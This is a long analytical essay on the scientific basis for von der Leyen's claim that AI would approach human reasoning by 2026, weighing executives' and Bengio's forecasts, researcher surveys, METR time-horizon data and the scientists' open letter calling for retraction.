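Dario Amodei is the most likely source of the date. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay on the good that AI could do. He wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and added in the same sentence that it could also take much longer. He then set timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after such AI arrives. In a 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the first essay as an attempt to lay out the dream of a civilisation that had dealt with the risks. Although the date was almost an aside in the first essay, Fast Company (2024) reported within weeks that Amodei believed such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

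Amodei's "powerful AI" goes far beyond AI that approaches human reasoning. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It would use a computer like a remote worker and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without help. Millions of copies could run at once, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He avoided the term AGI because he found it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction.

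He repeated the forecast on 11 February 2025, the day of von der Leyen's Paris speech, in a statement Anthropic published about the summit. He wrote that the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This is a better forecast than the October one because it gives a latest date as well as an earliest one. He also called for more urgency about AI's risks, its economic effects and the need for democracies to keep the lead.

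Amodei mostly extrapolates. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, he said that models had been at the level of a high-school student, then an undergraduate, and were now starting to reach that of a PhD student. If that trend simply continues, the forecast date is 2026 or 2027. He also said that many things could derail it, such as a shortage of training data or a disruption to chip production in Taiwan. The extrapolation relies on what researchers call scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers train them with more computing power. In a later essay on AI and politics, Amodei wrote that if the scaling laws hold for only "a year or two longer", powerful AI is likely. His forecast therefore depends on a condition that people can examine without inside information.

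Two other statements come closer to von der Leyen's wording. In August 2023, Amodei told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that a model which seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. That would be between August 2025 and August 2026, which fits the weak reading of her claim quite well. Then, in March 2025, Anthropic sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited Amodei's essay, although Amodei had written only "could" in the essay. So Anthropic had turned a possibility into an expectation two months before the Commission President did. If her staff read that document, or news reports based on it, they could have taken both the year and the words "we expect" from there.

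### Huang's tests and Altman's agents

Jensen Huang gave his best-known forecast on 1 March 2024, at an economic forum at Stanford University. Asked how long it would take to build computers that think like people, he said it depended on the definition. If it meant doing well on every test people could imagine, he guessed AI would manage it within five years, so by about March 2029. He said AI could already pass bar exams but still struggled with specialist medical exams, such as those in gastroenterology. By other definitions, he said, human-like AI might be much further away, because scientists disagree about how the human mind works and it's hard for engineers to build something undefined.

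He said much the same at Nvidia's conference later that month, where he suggested a set of tests on which a program does perhaps 8% better than most people. Huang was in effect separating the weak reading from the strong one, since he gave a date for the weak reading but declined to give one for the strong.

A year later, in March 2025, he told the same annual conference that AI now needed easily 100 times as much computation as people had expected a year before. Part of the cause was "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before they answer. "Reasoning" here refers to a technique that products already used. An official searching for Huang's views on AI reasoning might well have found this speech, but in it he was forecasting demand for chips, not when AI would come close to people.

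Sam Altman's essays are bolder in tone than Huang's remarks but give fewer dates. In "Reflections", from January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood the term, but he did not say when it would be built. His one dated forecast was that the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "may" join the workforce in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce.

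"Three Observations", which he posted on 9 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, has a definition. Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and took it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Systems that "start to point to AGI", he wrote, were coming into view. His reasons were three regularities:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up therefore costs several times as much as the last.
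- The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.
- The economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The first regularity is a claim about technology and is rather discouraging by itself. The third, for which he offered no data, makes the spending sound worthwhile.

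In the same essay, Altman described an AI software engineer that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. But it would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He thought people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024.

He gave a timeframe only in other statements. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In September 2024 he had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032.

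### Bengio's ranges

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. The success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. In other writing that year, he estimated with high confidence that AI would match or surpass people in 5 to 20 years, or roughly between 2028 and 2043.

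He was also the first author of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in the journal Science in May 2024, a year before the speech. He and 24 co-authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, argued there that the world must "take seriously the possibility" that general AI systems will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. They admitted that nobody knows for certain how AI will develop. Their reasons were that companies had the money to make training runs a hundred times larger or more, and that AI was beginning to speed up AI research. Of all the candidates, this paper best fits the Commission's phrase about an analysis of the scientific literature. It also has the least precise date. (Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 as well, which is a survey of the evidence and not a personal forecast.)

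### The forecasts side by side

| Person | What he forecast | Date | Main hedge | Reason given | Stake in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working alone for days or weeks | As early as 2026; later, possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030 | Could take much longer | Steady gains from more computing power | Heads and part-owns Anthropic, which sells AI models and was raising billions |
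| Huang | AI that does well on every test people can think of | About 2029 | By other definitions, perhaps much later | Progress on professional exams | Heads and part-owns Nvidia, which sells the chips |
| Altman | AI agents joining the workforce; AGI | 2025 for agents; no date for AGI in the two essays, "probably" by January 2029 in an interview | AGI is weakly defined; agents will be uneven and need supervision | More resources give more intelligence, and prices fall fast | Heads OpenAI, which sells AI models and was raising billions |
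| Bengio | AI that matches or surpasses people | About 2028 to 2043; "this decade or the next" | The wide range itself | Larger training runs, and AI speeding up AI research | University professor whose research and public role centre on AI safety |

### From "as early as" to "we expect"

None of the four gave 2026 as a central estimate. Only Amodei named that year for anything like human-level AI, and he gave it as the earliest plausible date. Huang's forecast points to 2029. Altman gave no date for AGI in his essays, and the deadline he gave in his interview, January 2029, allows for 2026 without singling it out. Bengio's range starts in about 2028, so he evidently thought 2026 unlikely, at least when he gave it. The middle of the four answers is around 2028 or 2029.

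There is a decent argument on the Commission's side, though. Amodei was forecasting something much harder than what von der Leyen described. AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields has already approached human reasoning, presumably some time earlier. In terms of probability:

P(AI approaches human reasoning by the end of 2026) ≥ P(powerful AI by the end of 2026)

If Amodei's "possibly" meant 20%, anyone who trusted him should have given her forecast at least a 20% chance, and probably a good deal more. But "we expect" normally means more than 50%. The other 30 points have to come from a view of how much earlier her easier milestone would arrive.

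On the weak reading, that view isn't hard to defend. Huang thought AI would do well on every test by 2029, which suggests it would do well on many of them by 2026. Altman expected useful but uneven agents in 2025. Amodei's 2023 remark about a generally well-educated person points directly to 2026. These predictions could reasonably have led someone to write that AI was likely to come close to people on many reasoning tasks by the end of 2026. Some would have replied that it already had by the time of the speech.

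Their statements give the strong reading much less support. AI that satisfied it would be nearly as capable as Amodei's powerful AI, so it is unlikely to arrive much earlier. Huang would not give a date for anything like it. Altman expected his AI software engineer to be surprisingly bad at some things, and the strong reading rules out that kind of unevenness.

All this assumes that somebody at the Commission reasoned from the four people's statements to the sentence in the speech. Neither press account of the disclosure mentions any such reasoning.

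Von der Leyen's Paris wording fits the four even worse. "Within a year's time" meant by February 2026, and none of them had forecast human-level AI so soon. Elon Musk had, writing in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", meaning 2025. He fits the "some" in "some expect", but the Commission did not cite him.

The four do support giving up the 2050 date. Even the late end of Bengio's range falls before it. That is enough to support the milder account that the Commission's spokesperson gave RTÉ in November. Von der Leyen's four sources would have fully supported her if she had said in May that several leading figures now expected human-level AI well before 2050, and that some thought it possible within two years.

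### What insiders know

The heads of AI companies have a real advantage as forecasters because they see models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months its staff knew something important about AI that outsiders could only guess at. When Altman wrote "Reflections" in January 2025, OpenAI already had o3, a reasoning model that the public could not use until April. Executives also know how many chips they have ordered and which research ideas look promising.

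This advantage is short-lived. In May 2025, a seven-month lead extended to about the end of that year, just before von der Leyen's "next year" began. To predict most of 2026, Altman and Amodei had to extend trend lines, which outsiders could also do. So their private knowledge should count for a lot in predicting what AI would do by the end of 2025, but for much less by the end of 2026.

Insiders also choose what to share. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's next big model was behind schedule and that its results did not yet justify the enormous cost. Altman published "Reflections" a couple of weeks later and did not discuss these problems. That need not be sinister, since no company publishes every disappointing experiment. But readers who get good news early and bad news late, or never, will tend to expect too much, even if each statement is true.

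A track record can make up for some of this if the forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. In March 2025, Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That forecast could be checked by the end of September, and an official preparing the Commission's reply that autumn would have found that it had been too early for the software industry as a whole. Amodei later described AI as "writing most of the code at major AI companies", which covers fewer companies and a smaller share. He was right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed, which is useful to know when judging his other forecast, for 2026.

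The powerful-AI forecast is much harder to check. In January 2026, fifteen months after the first essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. The earliest date had slipped by about a year, but that did not make him wrong, because he had only ever said "could". As evidence of progress, he cited METR, an organisation that tests AI on tasks and records how long they take people. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. Outsiders can examine that figure, and it was still far short of the weeks of unaided work in Amodei's definition.

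### What they had to gain

In the passage that peberanek reproduced, the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen dismissed the three executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The profit motive is easy to document. In March 2025, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and OpenAI announced that it was raising up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Neither company was profitable, so their valuations depended on what investors thought AI would be able to do in a few years, which is what Amodei and Altman were forecasting. Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion in its financial year to January 2025, almost nine tenths of it from data centres.

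A motive is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not make a forecast false. A chemist who works for a drug company may be right about the drug. These people would probably have sounded optimistic in public whether human-level AI was two years away or ten, so a listener learns little from their optimism and has to judge the forecasts by the forecasters' reasons and record.

By the same logic, the most believable parts of their statements are those that didn't help their companies. Huang added that some kinds of human-like AI might be much further off, and Altman warned that agents would need a lot of supervision. An outsider should have kept these qualifications, but von der Leyen included none of them in her speech.

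Amodei is the hardest of the three to judge. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), an admiring piece for lawyers who work with technology, contrasts him with Altman, whom it calls a salesman. It cites Amodei's doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, his postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school and his years as OpenAI's vice president of research. These credentials are good evidence that he understands the technology, but they don't change his interests, which are much like Altman's, since each runs a company that needs large sums from investors. He does at least publish his reasons and name things that would prove him wrong. He has also warned for years about AI's dangers, which some people take as a sign of sincerity and others as a subtler kind of advertising, because a product that might be dangerous must also be powerful. Of the scientists' two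 charges, ideology seems to fit him better than profit. He appears to believe the forecast, though he could still be reading too much into a trend.

Altman's financial interest in OpenAI was less direct than it might appear. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, though his influence and reputation depended on its success. He also had an unusual reason to be careful with the word AGI, because OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, treated AGI differently from earlier technology. In a footnote to "Three Observations", he said he was not using the term in the contractual sense. Because the word had legal consequences for his company, his use of it is a poor guide to the state of the science. Altman also had some power to make his forecast about agents come true by the date he gave. OpenAI released an agent for programmers on 16 May 2025, four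 days before von der Leyen's speech. The forecast was partly an announcement of OpenAI's own products, which made it more reliable in the short run but weak evidence about human-level AI.

Huang knew better than almost anyone how much computing power the leading AI developers planned to buy, because nearly all of them are Nvidia customers. Those plans are valuable evidence about investment but only indirect evidence about reasoning, since the developers could be spending on something that will disappoint them. Huang gains from their spending whether or not they do. Shrishak and Birhane describe him as having a vested interest in AI hype, and note that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had also endorsed him in a speech. Even so, his March 2024 guess of five years, or about 2029, was among the more cautious of the executives' forecasts.

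The three executives were not independent of one another either. Amodei had worked for Altman at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both depended on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI in October 2024. All three men based their optimism on the same trend, that more computing power yields better models. The TechCentral.ie columnist who criticised von der Leyen accepts that the weight of expert opinion should sometimes persuade people. That weight depends on how independently the experts reached their views, and all three executives would have been wrong if the trend had stopped.

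Bengio had no access to unreleased models and no AI company to promote, although he had co-founded one, Element AI, which ServiceNow bought in 2020. He relied on published research and his long experience in the field. He did have a professional stake, because the sooner very capable AI seems likely, the stronger the case for the safety research he now does and asks governments to fund. In June 2025, after the speech but before the disclosure, he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation for that research, with about $30 million from donors. But his change of mind in 2023 was hard on him, because he had to say in public that the technology he had spent his life building might be dangerous, and he fell out with some old colleagues over it.

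Of the four, he had the least to gain from a date as early as 2026, and his range points away from it.

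## What surveys and tests showed in 2020 and in May 2025

Press accounts of the disclosure give no source for the old date of "around 2050" in von der Leyen's claim. If there was a source, it was probably something the Commission had written or read by 2020, when EU governments were settling the long-term budget.

### Looking for 2050 in the Commission's papers

The most likely place for a Commission forecast of human-level AI is its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, less than three months into von der Leyen's presidency. The paper covers investment, skills, data and a possible AI law, but it does not discuss human-level AI or give a date for it. The Commission did forecast data growth, expecting the world's production of data to rise from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

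The White Paper also quotes the definition of AI from *A Definition of AI* (2018) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, advisers whom the Commission had appointed that year. Under this definition, AI systems collect data, reason about it and choose the best action to reach a goal. The advisers were thus already using "reasoning" for something ordinary AI did in 2018, and their definition does not compare it with human reasoning.

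*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), comes closest to giving a date. JRC scientists contrasted the "narrow" AI of the day with general AI, which they thought would involve consciousness, an unusually demanding condition. They called general AI "many years away" and added that private-sector experts did not expect it for several decades. Three decades from 2018 is 2048, which a speechwriter could have rounded to "around 2050". But the passage gives no year, and the JRC says the report is not Commission policy.

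The JRC took this estimate from a 2016 US government paper. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, covered what appears to be the same paper and reported that its estimates ran "from 2030 to centuries from now". The US experts also warned of a long history of excessive optimism about AI. So the Commission's scientists, like the officials who wrote the disclosure, relied on people in industry for the timing of human-level AI, but in 2018 those people were cautious.

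No known Commission document from 2018 to 2020 gives 2050 as the date. When von der Leyen said "we thought", she may have meant what experts in general believed, which can be checked against surveys.

### What researchers expected before the budget deal

The year 2050 does appear in the results of a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040 overall, but it was 2050 among the 29 respondents on a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors and among the 26 respondents from the Greek AI association.

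The sample was weak. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only those 29 were leading AI experts, and that the largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference for people who specialise in trying to build AGI. That group's median was 2040, which probably made the overall date earlier, so 2050 is the better summary of what established researchers thought. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made.

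The second survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), was larger and asked about a harder milestone. Grace and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses in May and June 2016. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

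Neither survey took place during the budget negotiations. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) collected the answers for *Forecasting AI Progress* much closer to that time, in September and October 2019 and in March 2020. The paper came out after the EU agreed its budget, but it records what researchers thought at the time. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast from 296 responses gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

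Zhang and colleagues also counted 19 surveys of this kind, going back to 1972. Most of the combined estimates since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. "Around 2050" is a fair summary of that range, though a little early compared with the surveys closest to the budget talks.

One problem with how von der Leyen used the date is that these surveys were about machines that could do most or all human work, including physical work. That goes well beyond "approach human reasoning". Researchers gave much earlier dates for narrower abilities. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to translate languages by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026, and thought 20 of 32 such milestones would probably arrive within ten years. So the surveys support the old date only on something like the strong reading of her claim.

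The word "only" is also a problem, because an even chance by 2050 allows for much earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, and those of the 2016 survey gave 10% by 2025. A budget planner relying on these surveys in 2020 should have allowed roughly a one-in-ten chance that machines would outperform people at every task before the budget ended in 2027. That chance would have been a better argument for flexibility than the one in the speech, because it doesn't depend on earlier forecasts having been wrong.

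### The survey that moved by 13 years

By May 2025 the Commission could have cited a newer and much larger survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The question about "every task" was worded as it had been in 2016, and 1,714 people answered it. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

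| Survey | Responses | What machines would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 (2050 among the most-cited authors) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019–20 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
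| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

The 2047 date is less reliable than it looks, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Both wordings describe the same belief, but respondents who named years put an even chance 17 years away, while those who named chances put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure combines the two sets of answers.

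Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave this an even chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. One possibility is that considering particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, made respondents more cautious. The gap is nearly three times the 24 years by which von der Leyen moved her date.

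Grace and colleagues received answers from only 15% of the people they contacted, though they found no sign that this had skewed the results much. They also warned that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Some earlier forecasts had already proved too late by 2025. ChatGPT could write a passable high-school essay in 2022, four years before the date researchers had given in 2016. An official could reasonably have suspected that 2047 was also too late, but the survey gave no basis for choosing 2026.

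### The two shifts compared

Over five years, von der Leyen moved the date about 24 years earlier, from about 2050 to 2026. Three surveys asked researchers about AI doing "every task". The year by which they gave this an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Their estimate therefore moved 14 years earlier over seven years, 13 of them between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift was a little over half as large as the one in the speech.

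The difference looks greater when measured by the time left. In 2020, 2050 was 30 years away, and in May 2025 the end of 2026 was 19 months away. The researchers surveyed in 2023 still thought an even chance was 24 years away, in 2047. If another survey in the spring of 2025 had brought that date forward by another 13 years, it would have been 2034.

The researchers surveyed did take an early date seriously. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027, so the chance by the end of 2026 must have been slightly lower, far short of the 50% or more that "we expect" implies. The year for a 10% chance had also moved less than the year for an even chance. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Researchers had become much more confident that such machines would arrive before 2050, but the year for a 10% chance was two years later than in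 2016.

That 10% is too low for the event in the speech, because "every task" includes physical work. The respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and AI could approach human reasoning long before that. But they also expected long waits for some tasks that consist almost entirely of reasoning. They predicted it would be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 years before it could prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years, or until 2050, before it could solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

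Respondents gave dates much closer to von der Leyen's for easier tasks. They thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, or write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. So the survey gives some support to the weak reading for 2026 and very little to the strong one.

### How long a task AI could finish

By May 2025 there was a direct measurement of AI progress as well as surveys of opinion, published by METR that March in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR wanted a scale that would work for both weak and strong models, so it measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes half the time.

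Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later revision of the paper, describe how this works. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a second or so, such as picking out a certain type of file from its name, and the longest took 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, for a total of 2,529 hours. AI models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve to the results:

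P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h equals log t, so the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

In the March version, the leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 managed two seconds. Anyone could have extended that line in May 2025. From the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to the end of 2026 is 22 months, or a little over three doublings, which turns 50 minutes into seven or eight hours. The forecast for "next year" would have been AI that finishes a working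 day's software task about half the time. (Kwa and colleagues later put OpenAI's o3, which came out a month before the speech, at 110 minutes. Starting from there roughly doubles the result.)

This is impressive and supports the weak reading better than any survey does, but a 50% success rate is not reliable. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success, so a model with a 50-minute horizon at 50% success would have one of about ten minutes. In a post announcing the results, quoted in a forum discussion, METR (2025) wrote that the best models "can only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long".

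The gap was closing at a predictable speed, though. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a commentary that appeared in the month of the speech, puts the gap between 50% and 80% success at about two doublings of task length. AI could therefore do a task with 80% success about 14 months after it could do it with 50% success. If the trend held, AI would handle 50-minute tasks with 80% success by mid-2026, still well below what the strong reading of the claim requires.

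The measurements also covered only a small part of human reasoning. Nearly all the tasks were in software or machine learning, with a clear goal that a computer could score automatically. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that required looking for information without being told to. The human times were also uncertain. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code, so a model could look slow or fast depending on which people it was compared with. Statisticians were still debating the method in October 2026, when *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found human time a good guide to difficulty overall, but with an irregularity for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

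METR projected that if the trend carried over to real software work, then within five years, or by about 2030, AI would be able to automate many tasks that take people a month. The projection did not identify 2026 as a turning point.

### Two expert panels in early 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covers 17 topics. The report (AAAI, 2025) has separate chapters on "AI Reasoning" and "Artificial General Intelligence", a distinction that von der Leyen's sentence blurs.

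The society also surveyed 475 people. Two thirds of them were academics and just over half were in North America, The Decoder reported. In the best-known result, reported by TechSpot, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI.

This bears directly on the disclosure, because the three executives were counting on more computing power, and about three quarters of the respondents doubted that this would be enough to reach AGI. But the question was about that method only, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon through some new technique. Developers were already adding techniques, as in their reasoning models. The result is good evidence that the executives' view was not the consensus, but it does not give a probability for 2026.

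The other panel had more official standing. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on general-purpose AI in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. They reported that experts disagreed even about the coming months and years, with some expecting progress to be slow and others expecting it to be rapid or extremely rapid. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already said that abilities were advancing rapidly but research on such AI was "not yet settled science".

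This report was the Commission's most convenient source. Negele and colleagues note that it gathers the views of experts nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU itself. For an official who wanted to rely on Bengio, its chair, the report carried more weight than any interview, because in it he had to reflect the views of colleagues who disagreed with him. It would have supported "some expect", the wording von der Leyen used in Paris two weeks after it came out, but not "we expect".

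### The Commission's own scientific advisers

The Commission could get help searching the literature from its Scientific Advice Mechanism, which provides independent evidence and recommendations when the commissioners ask for them. One part draws on more than 100 academies across Europe, and another is a small group of chief scientific advisors.

The commissioners had already used the mechanism for advice on AI. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, asked for advice on AI in research and innovation, according to KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences, which nominated one of the experts. The advisors recommended a European institute to give scientists computing power, cloud services and training, and a council to fund the use of AI in all disciplines. Vestager's request was about how scientists should use AI. No request to the mechanism for advice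 on AI timelines is publicly known.

A full review by the mechanism would have been excessive for two sentences in a budget speech. The JRC was better placed to help at short notice because it had launched AI Watch, a facility for monitoring developments in AI, in December 2018. The survey papers and METR's results were free to read, with their main numbers in the abstracts, so one scientist could have summarised them for a speechwriter in an afternoon.

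There is no public sign that anyone asked the JRC for this either, but the disclosure leaves the possibility open, because the Commission cited the "professional knowledge" of its services and the JRC is one of them. If JRC scientists did supply the new date, their estimate had changed from "several decades" in 2018 to one year in 2025.

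## The scientists' letter and the Commission's defence

The scientists had read the disclosure before they wrote to von der Leyen, and they based their case on it. In the extract that peberanek reproduced, they call her claim an "unscientific and inaccurate statement that AI is nearing human reasoning". These are separate charges, because a forecast made without a sound method or good evidence is unscientific even if it later comes true. In November 2025 the signatories had good evidence that the claim was unscientific, but it was hard to prove that it was inaccurate because the year it concerned had not begun.

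### The signatories and their three requests

ICCL published the letter and announced it to the press. Shrishak, who had made the access-to-documents request, was one of the first 73 signatories. The 73 came from cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Two were members of the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI, according to saubeidl's *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv.

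Several of the scientists study the subject in dispute. Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and Mark Blokpoel work in computational cognitive science, which builds mathematical models of how people think. Dagmar Monett directs a computer science department, and Eduardo Alonso is a professor of AI. Abeba Birhane runs a laboratory at Trinity College Dublin that audits AI models and the data behind them.

Some of the signatories had campaigned together before. In June 2025, Guest and van Rooij (2025) published an open letter against the adoption of AI in universities, writing that "reasoned resistance must always be an option". One reader of the November list was puzzled that so many of the signatories were Dutch. Guest and van Rooij both work at Radboud University in Nijmegen, which may explain it.

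The number of signatures passed 200 within a week, nearly three times the original total. Shrishak and Birhane called the larger group "scientists and scholars", a looser term than "experts in artificial intelligence", the phrase in the letter's first line. A signature count mostly shows how widely a letter circulated, since nobody records how many people read it and declined to sign.

The signatories asked von der Leyen to do three things:

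- Retract the claim.
- "Diligently evaluate" other marketing claims about AI.
- Seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

The first concerns one particular view, but the last two concern how the Commission forms its views, so someone who thought the forecast was right could still support them.

In its announcement, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, ICCL also accused the President of promoting hype instead of dealing with harms that citizens already face from AI, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. This criticism concerns her priorities rather than her forecast, since those harms would be just as urgent if the forecast were correct.

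### Three executives and a missing professor

The scientists argued that von der Leyen had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose statements, they said, serve profit and ideology. In their view, by repeating those statements without checking them, she damaged the EU's credibility, fed a speculative bubble and made it harder for Commission staff to judge the companies they regulate.

The letter's account of von der Leyen's sources leaves out Bengio, whom the Commission had also named. The omission simplifies the letter's argument, because "marketing statements" poorly describes what Bengio, a university professor with no AI product to sell, had published.

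Yet Bengio would have helped the signatories more than he hurt them, because his range for human-level AI began in about 2028. They could have told von der Leyen that the only academic on the Commission's list did not expect AI to approach human reasoning within a year, although she had said "we" expected it. That would have been more damaging than any remark about profits.

They have not explained why they left him out. One possible reason is that some of them object to all talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. Shrishak and Birhane wrote a week later that policymakers should stop using such "unscientific discourse", and Bengio is among the best-known people who fear superintelligence. He and Geoffrey Hinton had both signed the October petition for a ban. The Decoder reported that the petition warned that companies were racing to build systems that could outthink people at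 nearly every cognitive task within "the coming decade". So the expectation of very capable AI was not limited to people with a financial stake in it, but the petition's ten-year timeframe does not support von der Leyen's date of 2026.

The word "relied" is open to doubt too, since the disclosure does not establish that anyone working on the speech had read these people's statements beforehand. But the Commission can hardly complain, because it had offered the names as the basis for the claim and the scientists took it at its word.

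### Profit, ideology and proof

An interested source can still be right. Even Walsh, who agreed with the letter, accepted that what industry figures tell politicians "may be true".

The signatories have a decent reply, because they complained that the President had repeated the executives' language "without independent scientific verification". A mayor who passes on a builder's assurance that a bridge is safe, without asking an engineer, has done something wrong even if the bridge turns out to be safe. On this view, von der Leyen should have had somebody check the forecast, and the complaint holds even if the forecast proves correct.

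It is less clear what the check should have involved. The signatories contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". No forecast of this kind can be formally proved, and the Commission would have to give up its economic forecasts if proof were required. Evidence is fairer to ask for, and in May 2025 the available evidence would have been the surveys of researchers and METR's measurements.

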